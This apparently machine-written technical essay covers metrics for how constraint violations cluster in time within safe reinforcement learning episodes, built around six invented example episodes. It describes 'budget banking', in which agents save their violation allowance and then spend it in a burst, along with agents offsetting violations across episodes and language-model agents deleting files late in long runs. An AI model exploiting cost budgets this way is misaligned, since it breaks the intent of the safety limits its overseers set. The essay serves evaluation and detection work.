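# Measuring how constraint violations cluster in time in agent behavior

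## What total cost leaves out, and six example episodes

An AI agent that works through a task step by step, whether it steers a robot or operates software, often runs under a limit on the total harm or expense it may cause along the way. Each rule violation adds to that total. Measuring how violations cluster in time means looking at the steps where they occur, as well as the total. The subject draws on reinforcement learning, where researchers train agents under such limits, and on bank risk control, where statisticians have tested since the 1990s whether breaches of a loss limit cluster. One pattern of particular interest is budget banking, in which the agent uses less of its limit than it could at first and then, because of the slack it has built up, commits a burst of violations.

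### Episodes, costs and budgets

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At every step it observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. One run from start to finish is an episode, and T is its length in steps. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

Safe reinforcement learning adds another number at each step, the step cost. It is positive on steps where the agent breaks the constraint, which are called violations, and zero on all other steps. Often the cost is either 0 or 1. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), simulated runners incur a cost of 1 for every step they spend above a speed limit. Costs can also vary in size. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) bases the cost on the kinetic energy a remote-controlled race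 car loses when it hits an obstacle.

The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget d:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the sum of the rewards over an episode, C = c(1) + c(2) + … + c(T) is the total cost, and E is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce. A problem of this form is a constrained Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes as the field's prevalent formalism.

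The budget in this formula limits the average cost per episode, so an agent may exceed it in some episodes if it stays far enough below it in others. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, although the cost in each of those ten episodes is four times the budget.

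*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, lists stricter versions, including one that requires total cost to stay within the budget with probability 1 (in effect, in every episode) and another that caps the cost of each step. Neither restricts the order in which costs occur. An every-episode budget still lets the agent incur the whole amount at once, and a fixed cap of 1 per step permits 25 violations in a row as well as 25 spread over the run.

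The averaged version is popular partly because it is convenient. Wachi and colleagues explain that cost then has the same mathematical structure as reward, so a training algorithm can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and maximize the difference. Lagrangian algorithms like this raise the multiplier when average cost exceeds the budget and lower it when average cost is below the budget. Tetteh and Fleming point out that the adjustment depends only on the gap between mean cost and budget, so two policies with equal mean cost receive the same correction even if they distribute that cost differently across episodes. The distribution of cost within an episode doesn't affect the correction either.

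Formal statements of the constraint often discount cost, multiplying a cost that falls t steps into the episode by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. A discounted total therefore depends on timing, but it counts the same run of violations for far less when the run comes later. With γ = 0.99, twenty-five violations in the first 25 steps add up to a discounted cost of 22.2, while the same violations starting at step 801 add up to about 0.007. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting plain sums, as *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) does, even though the benchmark's formal constraint uses discounted cost.

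### What evaluations report

The most common safety measure is mean episode cost. Tomilin and colleagues average it over 128 evaluation episodes and call a policy safe when the result is below 25. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for the field, compares mean cost with the same target. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the benchmark suite that supplies many of the tasks, divides cost by the limit, so a value of 1 means a policy is exactly at the limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) averages cost over the last 50 episodes of training and also reports a safety probability.

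Cost rate is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps the agent took. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, list it among the standard metrics. It can distinguish methods with similar final costs. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), two methods ended training on a navigation task with mean costs of 24.6 and 25.6. Their cost rates were 0.0177 and 0.0251, so one had incurred about 30% less cost per step during training.

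Some work also reports how often episodes exceed the budget and by how much. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) defines the violation rate as the share of training episodes whose total cost exceeds the budget, and the violation magnitude as the mean excess among those episodes. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses a much stricter standard for the violation rate, counting every episode that incurs any penalty. Tetteh and Fleming instead average the worst 10% of episode totals, a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR). CPO, one of the five standard algorithms they tested, had a mean cost of 19 on a navigation task with a budget of 25, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

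*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why the extra figures are useful. It studies agents whose parameters stay fixed after training and which adapt to a new task using the record of their earlier steps and episodes. The baseline, Safe AD, imitates recorded learning histories. The paper's variant, A-Lag, also makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely, and adjusts the strength of that penalty after each episode based on the episode's total cost. Two of the test tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, involve simulated running robots with a hidden speed limit. Their episodes last 200 steps, and the budget varies between 0 and 15.

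| | HalfCheetah, Safe AD | HalfCheetah, A-Lag | Ant, Safe AD | Ant, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 3.70 | 3.59 | 5.55 | 4.08 |
| Share of episodes over budget | 12.3% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 18.4% |
| Mean excess, all episodes | 2.46 | 1.99 | 2.17 | 2.23 |
| Mean excess, over-budget episodes only | about 20 | about 13 | about 6 | about 12 |

The third row is the product of the second and the fourth. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a slightly lower mean cost but went over budget more often, by less each time. On Ant, it roughly halved the share of over-budget episodes, but those episodes exceeded the budget by about twice as much, so the mean excess hardly changed. The difference in mean cost on HalfCheetah is too small to rely on, since the interval that Kwon and colleagues computed over test tasks includes zero. Even so, comparing the two methods on mean cost alone would miss most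 of the difference between them.

All of these figures are computed from episode totals (the cost rate also uses the number of steps). They are order-independent statistics, so shuffling the steps within each episode would not change the mean cost, cost rate, share over budget, excess or CVaR of totals. If an Ant episode went over budget by 12, the robot may have drifted over the speed limit a dozen separate times or held one sprint, and the published numbers would be the same. The missing information is not hard to get, since Kwon and colleagues record the cost of every step and give the agent its remaining budget during the episode.

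Eckel and colleagues are an exception to this practice. They object that expected total cost treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones alike, and they propose a metric that uses the longest unbroken run of violations.

### Six episodes with the same total

Six invented episodes illustrate what total cost leaves out. Each lasts 1,000 steps with a budget of 25, as in all of Tetteh and Fleming's tasks, and has a total cost of exactly 25.

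| Episode | Where the cost falls | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| EVEN | Cost 1 at steps 40, 80, 120, …, 1000 | 25 |
| RANDOM | Cost 1 at each of 25 steps drawn at random | 25 |
| LATE BURST | Cost 1 at every step from 801 to 825 | 25 |
| EARLY BURST | Cost 1 at every step from 1 to 25 | 25 |
| HAZARD VISITS | Cost 1 in five runs of five steps, starting at steps 101, 301, 501, 701 and 901 | 25 |
| SINGLE SEVERE STEP | Cost 25 at step 801 | 1 |

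The measures in current use do not distinguish the six episodes. Each has a total cost of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 and no excess over the budget. A rule that requires a cost strictly below 25, such as the one in *CRAX*, would fail all six. Counting violations separates only SINGLE SEVERE STEP from the other five, which all have the same count.

RANDOM is the comparison case, because chance alone produces some clumping. When 25 violations fall on random steps out of 1,000, at least two land on neighboring steps in about 46% of draws, so two violations in a row are weak evidence of a cause other than chance. The runs of five in HAZARD VISITS are stronger evidence, but the cause may be innocent, such as a robot whose route crosses the same dangerous patch five times.

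### When timing matters

Whether the order of costs matters depends on how harm builds up. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish quantities that suit a cumulative budget, such as fuel or total exposure, from limits on joint torque or ground force in a walking body. Those limits describe how well the gait is holding up at each moment, so staying within them earlier does not permit the agent to strain a joint later. In the extreme case, Kushwaha and colleagues note, a robot that exceeds its torque limit even once can suffer irreversible damage.

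In other cases, between those two, harm grows faster than in proportion to the cost within a short period. Suppose, for example, that each unit of cost warms a motor by one degree, and the motor loses 5% of its excess heat at every step. The motor's temperature peaks at about 1.15 degrees above normal in EVEN, 4.5 in HAZARD VISITS, 14.5 in LATE BURST and EARLY BURST, and 25 in SINGLE SEVERE STEP. If the motor fails at 10 degrees above normal, EVEN and HAZARD VISITS do no damage, and the other three destroy it. A drug that the body clears at a limited rate works in much the same way, because a patient may tolerate an amount spread over a week that would be poisonous if taken within an hour.

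A burst of violations can also overload recovery, for example if a human reviewer needs 20 steps to reverse each one. In EVEN, the reviewer finishes each repair before the next violation. In LATE BURST, the reviewer starts at step 801, completes nine repairs by the end of the episode and leaves 16 undone. In EARLY BURST, the backlog grows just as fast, but the reviewer has cleared it by step 501. The number of violations left unrepaired at the end therefore depends on when the burst occurs as well as how dense it is.

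A cruder calculation covers all six episodes. If we divide each episode into 25 blocks of 40 steps and set the harm in a block equal to the square of its cost, total harm is 25 for EVEN, about 48 on average for RANDOM, 125 for HAZARD VISITS and 625 for each of the other three. If the harm in a block equaled its cost instead, the total would be 25 for every episode.

These damage laws are invented, and whether a real application follows anything like them is an empirical question. Eckel and colleagues assert that a long violation does more harm than a few occasional ones. That sounds plausible for their robots, but they do not measure harm.

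For many constraints, each violation does separate, fixed damage, so total cost is the right measure and timing doesn't matter. An agent that sends 25 customers a wrong invoice does about the same harm whether it sends them in one minute or over a month. A burst may even be better, because an overseer has a chance of noticing it. If a rule stops the agent after three violations within ten steps, LATE BURST ends at step 803 with a cost of 3, while EVEN never triggers the rule and reaches the full 25. The rule doesn't help with SINGLE SEVERE STEP, where the whole cost comes before anyone can react. So a timing statistic should be reported alongside total cost but cannot replace it, and how much weight it deserves depends on the kind of harm.

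### Running slack

To study budget banking in particular, an evaluator needs to know how far ahead of or behind its allowance the agent was at each moment. Running slack is the budget that the agent would have used by now at an even rate, minus the cost it has actually incurred. With C(t) for the cost up to and including step t,

slack(t) = d·t/T − C(t)

which for the six episodes is 0.025t − C(t). A positive value means that the agent has underspent so far. All six episodes end at zero, since each uses its budget exactly, but they get there by very different paths.

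| Episode | Highest slack | Lowest slack |
|---|---|---|
| EVEN | 0.975, just before each violation | 0 |
| RANDOM | varies by draw | varies by draw |
| LATE BURST | 20, at step 800 | −4.375, at step 825 |
| EARLY BURST | 0, at the start and the end | −24.375, at step 25 |
| HAZARD VISITS | 2.5, just before each run | −2.375, at the end of each run |
| SINGLE SEVERE STEP | 20, at step 800 | −4.975, at step 801 |

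In LATE BURST the slack rises steadily for 800 steps, by which point the agent has saved four fifths of its budget. After 20 violations in the burst the slack is still 0.5, but the next violation takes it below zero, and it climbs back to zero over the last 175 steps. The violations in EARLY BURST are just as concentrated, but the agent has saved nothing when they begin. The slack falls to about −24.4 within 25 steps and recovers over the rest of the episode. In RANDOM the slack averages zero at every step, and its standard deviation peaks at about 2.5 halfway through, so a slack of 20 is far outside what random placement would produce.

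Some training methods already track a related quantity, the remaining budget. Kwon and colleagues give it to the agent, and Tetteh and Fleming test agents that observe it as a fraction of the total budget. But remaining budget doesn't account for how much of the episode is left. At step 800 the agent has 25 units left in LATE BURST and 5 in EVEN. We have to compare these amounts with the 5 units that even spending would leave to see that the first agent is 20 units ahead of schedule and the second is exactly on schedule.

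The even rate is a convention, and not always a sensible one. In a task whose dangers all come near the end, a careful agent will show large positive slack without deliberately holding back its allowance. Slack also shows how much of the allowance an agent has used, but not why. An agent that met its first hazard at step 801 and blundered through it for 25 steps would have the same slack curve as one that had been waiting to use its allowance.

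## Budget banking and other reasons why violations cluster

Running slack measures how much of its allowance an agent has saved. Budget banking is the claim that the agent uses its allowance more slowly than the even rate for a while, so slack builds up, and then commits a burst of violations because that slack is available. This implies that in the same situation with less slack, the agent would have violated less or not at all.

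The causal part doesn't require a plan. An agent may have unused allowance because it happened to meet no hazards, and it still banks if it then takes a risk it would have declined with less allowance left.

LATE BURST clearly has both the underspending and the burst, while EARLY BURST has only the burst. In HAZARD VISITS, the slack before each run of violations is 2.5, between one and two standard deviations above the average for random placement, which is weak evidence of saving. SINGLE SEVERE STEP has as much slack as LATE BURST but only one violation, so strictly it contains no burst. An evaluator who cares more about cost than counts may still want to treat it as the extreme case of a burst.

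The record of LATE BURST doesn't show why the burst happened. Suppose a fixed-route robot crosses a flooded stretch of floor at steps 801 to 825 because the stretch is on its route, and would cross it whatever its budget. A budget-checking robot crosses only if it has at least 25 units left, and otherwise takes a dry detour. If neither robot has incurred any cost by step 800, both produce the same episode. If each has already incurred a cost of 15, the fixed-route robot still crosses and ends at 40, while the budget-checking robot takes the detour and ends at 15. Only the budget-checking robot banks, and an evaluator has to compare episodes with different amounts of slack to find that out.

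### Which agents can bank

Slack depends on accumulated cost and elapsed time. Many policies in safe reinforcement learning receive neither and choose each action from the current observation alone. Such a policy behaves the same way in the same place however much of its budget it has used, so it cannot bank budget unless the observation reveals time or cost indirectly, as a steadily falling battery gauge does. Its violations may still cluster, because consecutive steps tend to happen close together and a dangerous place produces several violations in a row.

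A policy that observes time but not cost is harder to classify. It can learn to avoid violations for 800 steps and then violate the constraint for the next 25, and training may have produced that schedule because the budget left room for it. But the policy would follow the schedule even in an episode where an accident at step 300 had used up the budget. The burst depends on the step number, so it is not banking under the definition above.

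Agents that receive their remaining budget as an input can bank it, including the agents of Kwon and colleagues and some of those that Tetteh and Fleming tested. Language-model agents can often bank budget without this input, since the text they read at each turn usually includes a record of their earlier actions, and they can count the violations in it.

Agents don't always use the budget information they are given. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told language-model agents their total and remaining budget at every turn. The budgets limited steps, generated tokens or API calls (requests to other software). The main test was AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out requests by writing code. With a budget of 36 steps, an untrained model with 9 billion parameters solved only 37% of tasks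 within budget. After training on task success alone, the model still used about the same amount of resources whatever budget the prompt stated.

Resource use followed the budget more closely once the training reward penalized going over it. Under three such rewards, the 9-billion-parameter model made about 1.9 API calls per step when it had 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when it had 32. This is good evidence that a language-model agent can learn to respond to a stated allowance. It is only indirect evidence about banking, because these budgets limit resources rather than violations, and whole-episode averages don't show whether the agent used more after using less earlier. Under a step budget it couldn't have, because every turn uses exactly one step.

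### Methods that carry unspent budget forward

Some recent methods use the remaining budget to decide which actions the agent may take. Whether they permit banking depends on how they treat unused budget.

In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) train policies from recorded data, without letting the agent experiment. One application is navigation in the Singapore Strait, where learning by trial and error is unacceptable. Their method, budget-conditioned reachability, first ignores reward and estimates the lowest expected future cost an agent could achieve. V(s) is that cost from state s, and Q(s,a) is the lowest expected cost if the agent takes action a first. The method then attaches a budget δ to the state and allows only actions with Q(s,a) ≤ δ, after which the agent can still keep its expected cost within budget. Finally, it trains the policy to collect as much reward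 as possible from the allowed actions.

In an environment without randomness, the budget changes after a step with cost c as follows:

δ′ = (δ − c)/γ

Dividing by γ compensates for discounting, since the same allowance covers more violations later in the episode. When γ is below 1, this division makes the unspent budget grow. If γ were 1, a step without violations would leave the budget unchanged, and the agent could carry all 25 units to step 801 and use them there.

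The budget grows quickly. The average cost in all six example episodes is 0.025 per step. At γ = 0.99, a steady cost at that rate adds up to a discounted total of about 2.5, so 2.5 is a comparable discounted budget. If no step can cost more than 1, the discounted cost of all future steps can't exceed 100. After 368 clean steps the budget has grown past 100, and from then on the rule allows every action. The agent could commit a violation at every one of the remaining 632 steps and still satisfy the discounted constraint.

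Brahmanage and Kumar use a different update for environments with randomness:

δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s,a))/γ

Here s′ is the state the agent lands in. The agent always receives enough budget to continue as safely as possible from there, plus whatever its last action left over, enlarged by the division. This surplus still carries forward, but it shrinks only when the agent chooses an action riskier than necessary, not when it has bad luck. An agent that has incurred high costs through bad luck may therefore have negative running slack and still have surplus left. An evaluator who looks for banking in such an agent should record δ and V(s) as well as the costs. The guarantee is also weaker than an every-episode budget, since it limits only the expected discounted cost.

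Brahmanage and Kumar report a mean cost below the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks they tested. Those averages don't show whether any policy exploited its growing budget. Policies trained on recordings tend to stay close to the recorded behavior, which may keep them from exploiting it.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the trained policy as it is and adds a controller that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The controller divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps. It multiplies the result by a context factor g, which is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the predicted cost of the proposed action is above this threshold, the controller substitutes a safer action. After t steps, the threshold for the next one is

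threshold = g · (d − C(t))/(T − t)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When g = 1, we can rewrite it in terms of running slack:

threshold = d/T + slack(t)/(T − t)

This is the even rate plus an equal share of the slack for each remaining step. Unspent budget therefore raises later thresholds, and the context factor can only dampen the rise. For an agent with a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps and no cost so far, the threshold develops like this:

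| Clean steps so far | Threshold for the next step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 |
| 500 | 0.05 |
| 800 | 0.125 |
| 900 | 0.25 |
| 975 | 1 |

If every violation costs exactly 1, the controller blocks all violations for the first 975 steps and then permits one at each of the last 25. Each violation lowers the remaining budget and the remaining time by one, so the ratio stays at 1 until the end. (The tiny constant delays the start by a step.) In Tomashevskiy's driving tasks, the cost varies with the distance to other vehicles, so the controller would loosen gradually.

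Tomashevskiy is motivated by the fact that an average budget permits short bursts of unsafe behavior, and he describes a controller that is more permissive early on and tightens as cost accumulates. This description is accurate for an agent that incurs cost early, but if the agent incurs none at first, the same formula makes the controller more permissive over time. Total cost stays within budget in both cases, as long as the cost predictions are accurate and a safe enough alternative action exists.

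Across four simulated driving tasks, the controller cut the mean collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. The baseline was the same policy without a controller, so the result doesn't show whether a budget-dependent threshold does better than a fixed one. It also doesn't show when the remaining collisions occurred.

Both methods permit banking, but neither causes it on its own. The policy must also have something to gain from violating late.

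### Patterns that resemble banking

Early spending, as in EARLY BURST, is the easiest pattern to rule out as budget banking, because the agent has no slack to draw on. A language-model agent might try a series of forbidden commands before it reads the system's rules. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary setup mistakes, such as assuming that a missing tool is available, also cluster early in a run.

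Some hazards last for several steps, so one bad decision can cause a run of violations. Tomashevskiy's cost depends on how close the car is to other vehicles, and a car that pulls in too close behind a truck stays too close until it drops back. HAZARD VISITS has five such runs, and a single longer run late in an episode would look like LATE BURST.

When the dangerous part of a task comes late, as in a delivery that ends in a crowded lobby, violations are harder to tell from banking, because even an agent that ignores its budget will have plenty of it unused by then. Danger can also grow because the agent is running out of a resource. In a safety audit of 2,518 runs by language-model agents, Rahman and colleagues flagged 65 unsafe actions and judged three quarters of them irreversible. Many of the 65 came late in long runs, when the agent's context (the text it can take into account) was filling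 up and it deleted files or freed resources to keep going.

Drift is a gradual decline in how well the agent keeps to its constraint. For example, an agent told to ask permission before each deletion may ask less often as the instruction gets further back in a long conversation. Suppose the chance of a violation rises linearly from zero at the start of the episode to 5% at step 1,000. The expected total is 25 violations, and the average slack halfway through is 6.25, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation under random placement. Drift alone can therefore create substantial apparent saving, although the later violations build up gradually instead of arriving in one block.

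### Chains of errors in language-model agents

One error can also cause others. An agent that mistakes a production database for a test copy may break a rule with every command it sends until it discovers the mix-up. Two studies from 2026 examine how errors spread through long runs.

Rahman and colleagues collected runs from software engineering, computer use and data analysis in biology. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and in the software and computer use runs every step is labeled correct or incorrect. Language models then sorted the 6,967 mistakes in those two domains into a scheme of 88 categories, of which 78 occurred. They also judged whether each mistake was new (a root error) or a consequence of an earlier one.

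Action errors, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, were the largest group, at 45% of all mistakes, but only 35% of them were root errors, compared with 69% of reasoning errors and 74% of memory errors. These percentages are approximate because two judge models agreed only moderately on which mistakes were root errors (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.64).

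The step labels show clustering without a judge model. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If only the previous step mattered, streaks of wrong steps would average 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. About one in nine computer-use streaks would reach five steps, as in HAZARD VISITS, but only about two in a million would reach 25, so this dependence alone would hardly ever produce a LATE BURST.

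These frequencies don't prove that one error causes the next, because they pool easy and difficult tasks. Agents could, for example, make errors on 1% of steps in 90% of their runs and on 50% of steps in the other 10%, with each step independent of the one before it within a run. In the pooled data, steps would then be wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 42.5% of the time after a wrong one. That is close to the software-engineering result, even though no error causes another. Pooling violations across episodes to measure clustering creates the same problem, which comparing steps within each run would avoid.

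Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the origin of failure in 95 failed runs of six systems of cooperating language-model agents. A language model read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs where they could express the fault's position as a share of the run, the fault came a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. They recorded drift in 36 of the 95 runs and a cascade of errors in 23, and a single run could have both.

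If the same pattern held in a 1,000-step episode, a fault at step 180 might cause its first violation around step 850, when slack has reached about 21. The record would show a long period of saving followed by violations, even though the agent never considered its budget. The delay is long partly because Wang and colleagues place the symptom where the agent delivers its failed result or the run ends, which is bound to be late. They also have no figure for agreement with human annotators on the symptom, though the origin they identified was within one step of a human-labeled decisive mistake in 59% of the 88 runs.

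Both studies count errors, but an error doesn't always violate a constraint. Rahman and colleagues label a step wrong if it takes the task off any path to a solution, which a harmless misreading can do. An agent can also break a safety rule while completing its task correctly. Rahman and colleagues report 65 unsafe actions, about one in every 39 runs, which is far too few to measure clustering within a run. The studies make chains of errors a plausible cause of clustered violations in language-model agents, but they don't measure how often such chains lead to violations.

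### Clean episodes that pay for a bad one

Banking happens within an episode, whereas an average budget lets violations in one episode be offset by savings in another. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of totaling violations during training. Both subtract the budget from the expected cost of the policy used in each episode. The soft total adds all the differences, so negative ones cancel positive ones, while the hard total adds only the positive ones.

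If training alternates between a policy with an expected cost of 0 and one with an expected cost of 50, and the budget is 25, the soft total after ten episodes is zero and the hard total is 125. Yu and colleagues note that researchers have observed such oscillation in practice. Lagrangian training can produce it, because a series of low-cost episodes lowers the penalty on cost.

Similarly, Lamb and colleagues point out that if one constraint covers episodes with different budgets, a single trained agent can exceed the tight budgets and compensate by staying under the generous ones. They therefore give each budget its own constraint in training.

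Counting only the overruns does not detect banking. All six example episodes use exactly 25 units, so none would add to a hard total computed from episode costs. Yu and colleagues work with expected cost, so even Tetteh and Fleming's example policy, which has a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten, has a hard total of zero. An agent can both offset across episodes and bank within them, and the two need separate measurements.

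### Does the cause matter?

An evaluator concerned only with harm may not need to know the agent's reasons. The motor that overheats in LATE BURST fails whether the agent was using up saved slack or crossing a hazard it could not avoid. A measure of clustering may be enough to decide whether this agent is safe enough to use in this environment. The definition of banking requires only that the burst depend on slack, so an evaluator does not need to establish intent to identify it.

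The right remedy depends on the cause. If the agent banks its budget, the constraint itself needs to change. Tomashevskiy's controller could cap its threshold at the even rate, so that it would still tighten after overspending but would no longer reward saving. With costs of 0 or 1, that cap would forbid every violation, so a limit on the cost within any short stretch of steps would be more practical. The robot whose only route crosses a 25-step hazard needs a safer route instead, because under either change it would stop at the edge with its allowance intact.

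For chains of errors, the remedy is to help the agent notice and correct its mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents often overlooked their first mistake but still solved the task 72% of the time, while computer-use agents usually noticed it but solved only 19%. They attribute the difference to feedback, because failing tests and error messages reveal mistakes that an agent's own reasoning misses. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state is less promising. Wang and colleagues read the records of their 95 runs and judged that this would have been enough in 35. In 56, they judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. Nobody has rerun the agents to check these judgments.

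The cause also affects what will happen when conditions change. If an operator raised the budget from 25 to 50, the fixed-route robot would still incur 25 on the flooded floor, but a banking agent could save up for a burst of 50.

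## Peak-to-average ratio and CVaR of per-step cost

An evaluator with hundreds of episodes can't study each episode's slack curve and needs a number that summarizes how concentrated the cost was. Two existing statistics compare an episode's worst steps with the rest. The peak-to-average ratio uses the single costliest step, and conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages a chosen fraction of the costliest steps. Both measure how much the cost is concentrated in a few large steps but ignore when those steps occur, so they can help reveal budget banking only when it takes the form of one severe act.

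### Definitions and origins

The peak-to-average ratio of an episode is its largest step cost divided by its mean step cost:

ratio = max c(t) / (C/T)

In an episode of T steps, the peak-to-average ratio is 1 if every step has the same cost and T if one step has all the cost. The ratio is undefined for an episode with no cost, because the mean is zero.

The peak-to-average ratio comes from electrical and network engineering. A radio transmitter has to handle its signal's highest power even if the average is far lower, and a network link sized for average traffic can't carry peak traffic. A traffic rate counts everything that arrives within an interval, such as a second, so a burst of packets raises the peak. But per-step cost covers only one step, so a burst of equally costly violations doesn't raise the peak.

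CVaR comes from finance, where value at risk (VaR) is another measure of risk. The 95% VaR of a portfolio is the smallest amount that its loss stays at or below with 95% probability. VaR doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that threshold might be, so CVaR averages them. In *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) introduced a technique for choosing portfolios that minimize CVaR, and noted that it could also be useful outside finance.

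To apply CVaR to the steps of an episode, we sort the steps by cost and average the worst fraction a. For an episode of 1,000 steps and a = 5%, that means the 50 costliest steps. (Finance usually gives the confidence level, 1 − a, which is 95% here.)

Shuffling the steps doesn't change the largest cost, the mean cost or the sorted list of costs, so neither the peak-to-average ratio nor CVaR depends on the order of the steps. CVaR therefore can't distinguish LATE BURST from EVEN at any value of a.

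### Costs of 0 or 1

If every violation costs 1, the two statistics contain no information beyond the total cost. Suppose an episode has K violations in T steps, with K at least 1. The largest step cost is 1 and the mean is K/T, so the peak-to-average ratio is T/K.

For CVaR there are two cases. If K is at most aT, the worst aT steps include all the violations, and their average cost is K/(aT). If K is larger than aT, every one of those steps is a violation, and the average is 1. Therefore

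CVaR = the smaller of 1 and K/(aT)

Since K is the total cost, both formulas depend only on the total once the evaluator has fixed T and a.

The ratio is also misleading because it falls as the agent violates more often. In a 1,000-step episode, it is 200 with 5 violations, 40 with 25, and 1 with a violation at every step. Adding 1,000 clean steps to any of these episodes doubles its ratio. CVaR does rise with the number of violations, but it stops rising once they fill the worst fraction a of steps. At a = 1%, a 1,000-step episode has a CVaR of 1 whether it contains 10 violations or 1,000.

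Applied to the six example episodes, the statistics can only separate SINGLE SEVERE STEP from the rest:

| Statistic | The five episodes with unit costs | SINGLE SEVERE STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Peak-to-average ratio | 40 | 1,000 |
| CVaR, worst 5% (50 steps) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CVaR, worst 2.5% (25 steps) | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 1% (10 steps) | 1 | 2.5 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% (1 step) | 1 | 25 |

### Choosing the level

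At the 5% level, CVaR is 0.5 for all six episodes, because the 50 costliest steps contain the whole cost of 25. Whenever an episode has at most aT costly steps, its CVaR is C/(aT), which is just the total cost in different units. For CVaR to add information beyond the total, the level has to be smaller than the share of costly steps, which is 2.5% in the five episodes with unit costs. The share is only 0.1% in SINGLE SEVERE STEP, but when comparing two episodes with the same total, the level only needs to be below the larger of their shares.

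The tail fraction for CVaR is easy to get wrong because 5% is a natural choice in finance. A portfolio gains or loses something almost every day, so the worst 5% of days all have substantial losses. An agent that keeps to a cost budget of 25 over 1,000 steps incurs no cost on most steps, so the worst 5% of its steps would include many with zero cost.

At a low enough level, CVaR equals the largest step cost. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, prove this for any finite set of values. At a level of 100%, CVaR equals the mean. The peak-to-average ratio is therefore the CVaR taken over only the worst step divided by the CVaR taken over all steps.

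In short episodes, CVaR can equal the maximum per-step cost. If a language-model agent takes 30 steps, for example, the worst 1% is less than one step, so CVaR is the cost of the worst step. The worst 5% is 1.5 steps. Under the rule in the 2002 paper, the step with the highest cost counts in full and the next highest counts half, so if their costs are 6 and 3, CVaR is (6 + 1.5)/1.5 = 5.

The same rule matters when many steps have equal costs, because averaging every cost above the VaR can then give the wrong CVaR. At the 5% level, the VaR of EVEN is 0, because 97.5% of its steps cost nothing. Its correct CVaR is 0.5, but the costs above 0 average 1, and the costs at or above 0 (all 1,000 of them) average 0.025. For SINGLE SEVERE STEP, averaging only the costs above the VaR gives 25, which is fifty times too high. Rockafellar and Uryasev call the average of costs above the VaR the upper CVaR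 and the average of costs at or above it the lower CVaR, and remark that few people appreciate the defects of these measures when the data are discrete. An evaluator who publishes a CVaR of step costs should explain how the calculation handles ties.

VaR would be a poor substitute for CVaR. At the 1% level, VaR is 1 for the five episodes with unit costs and 0 for SINGLE SEVERE STEP, so the episode with the worst single act would appear to be the safest.

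### Three quantities called CVaR of cost

In work on agents, "CVaR of cost" can refer to at least three quantities. Here, step CVaR means the average of the worst step costs, episode CVaR means the average of the worst episode totals, and window CVaR means the average of the worst windowed costs. Tetteh and Fleming's measure is an episode CVaR.

Xia and Glynn (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion*, observe that most earlier research applied CVaR to accumulated cost. They apply it to the cost at individual time steps instead, because a cautious investor may be unable to tolerate large swings along the way even if the final return varies little. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies the same idea to rewards.

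The table shows all three for an agent that repeats one of the example episodes every time. For window CVaR, we divide each episode into 40 blocks of 25 steps and average the costs of the two highest-cost blocks, which are the worst 5%.

| Episode | Step CVaR, worst 1% | Episode CVaR, any level | Window CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| RANDOM | 1 | 25 | usually 2 to 3 |
| LATE BURST | 1 | 25 | 12.5 |
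| EARLY BURST | 1 | 25 | 12.5 |
| HAZARD VISITS | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| SINGLE SEVERE STEP | 2.5 | 25 | 12.5 |

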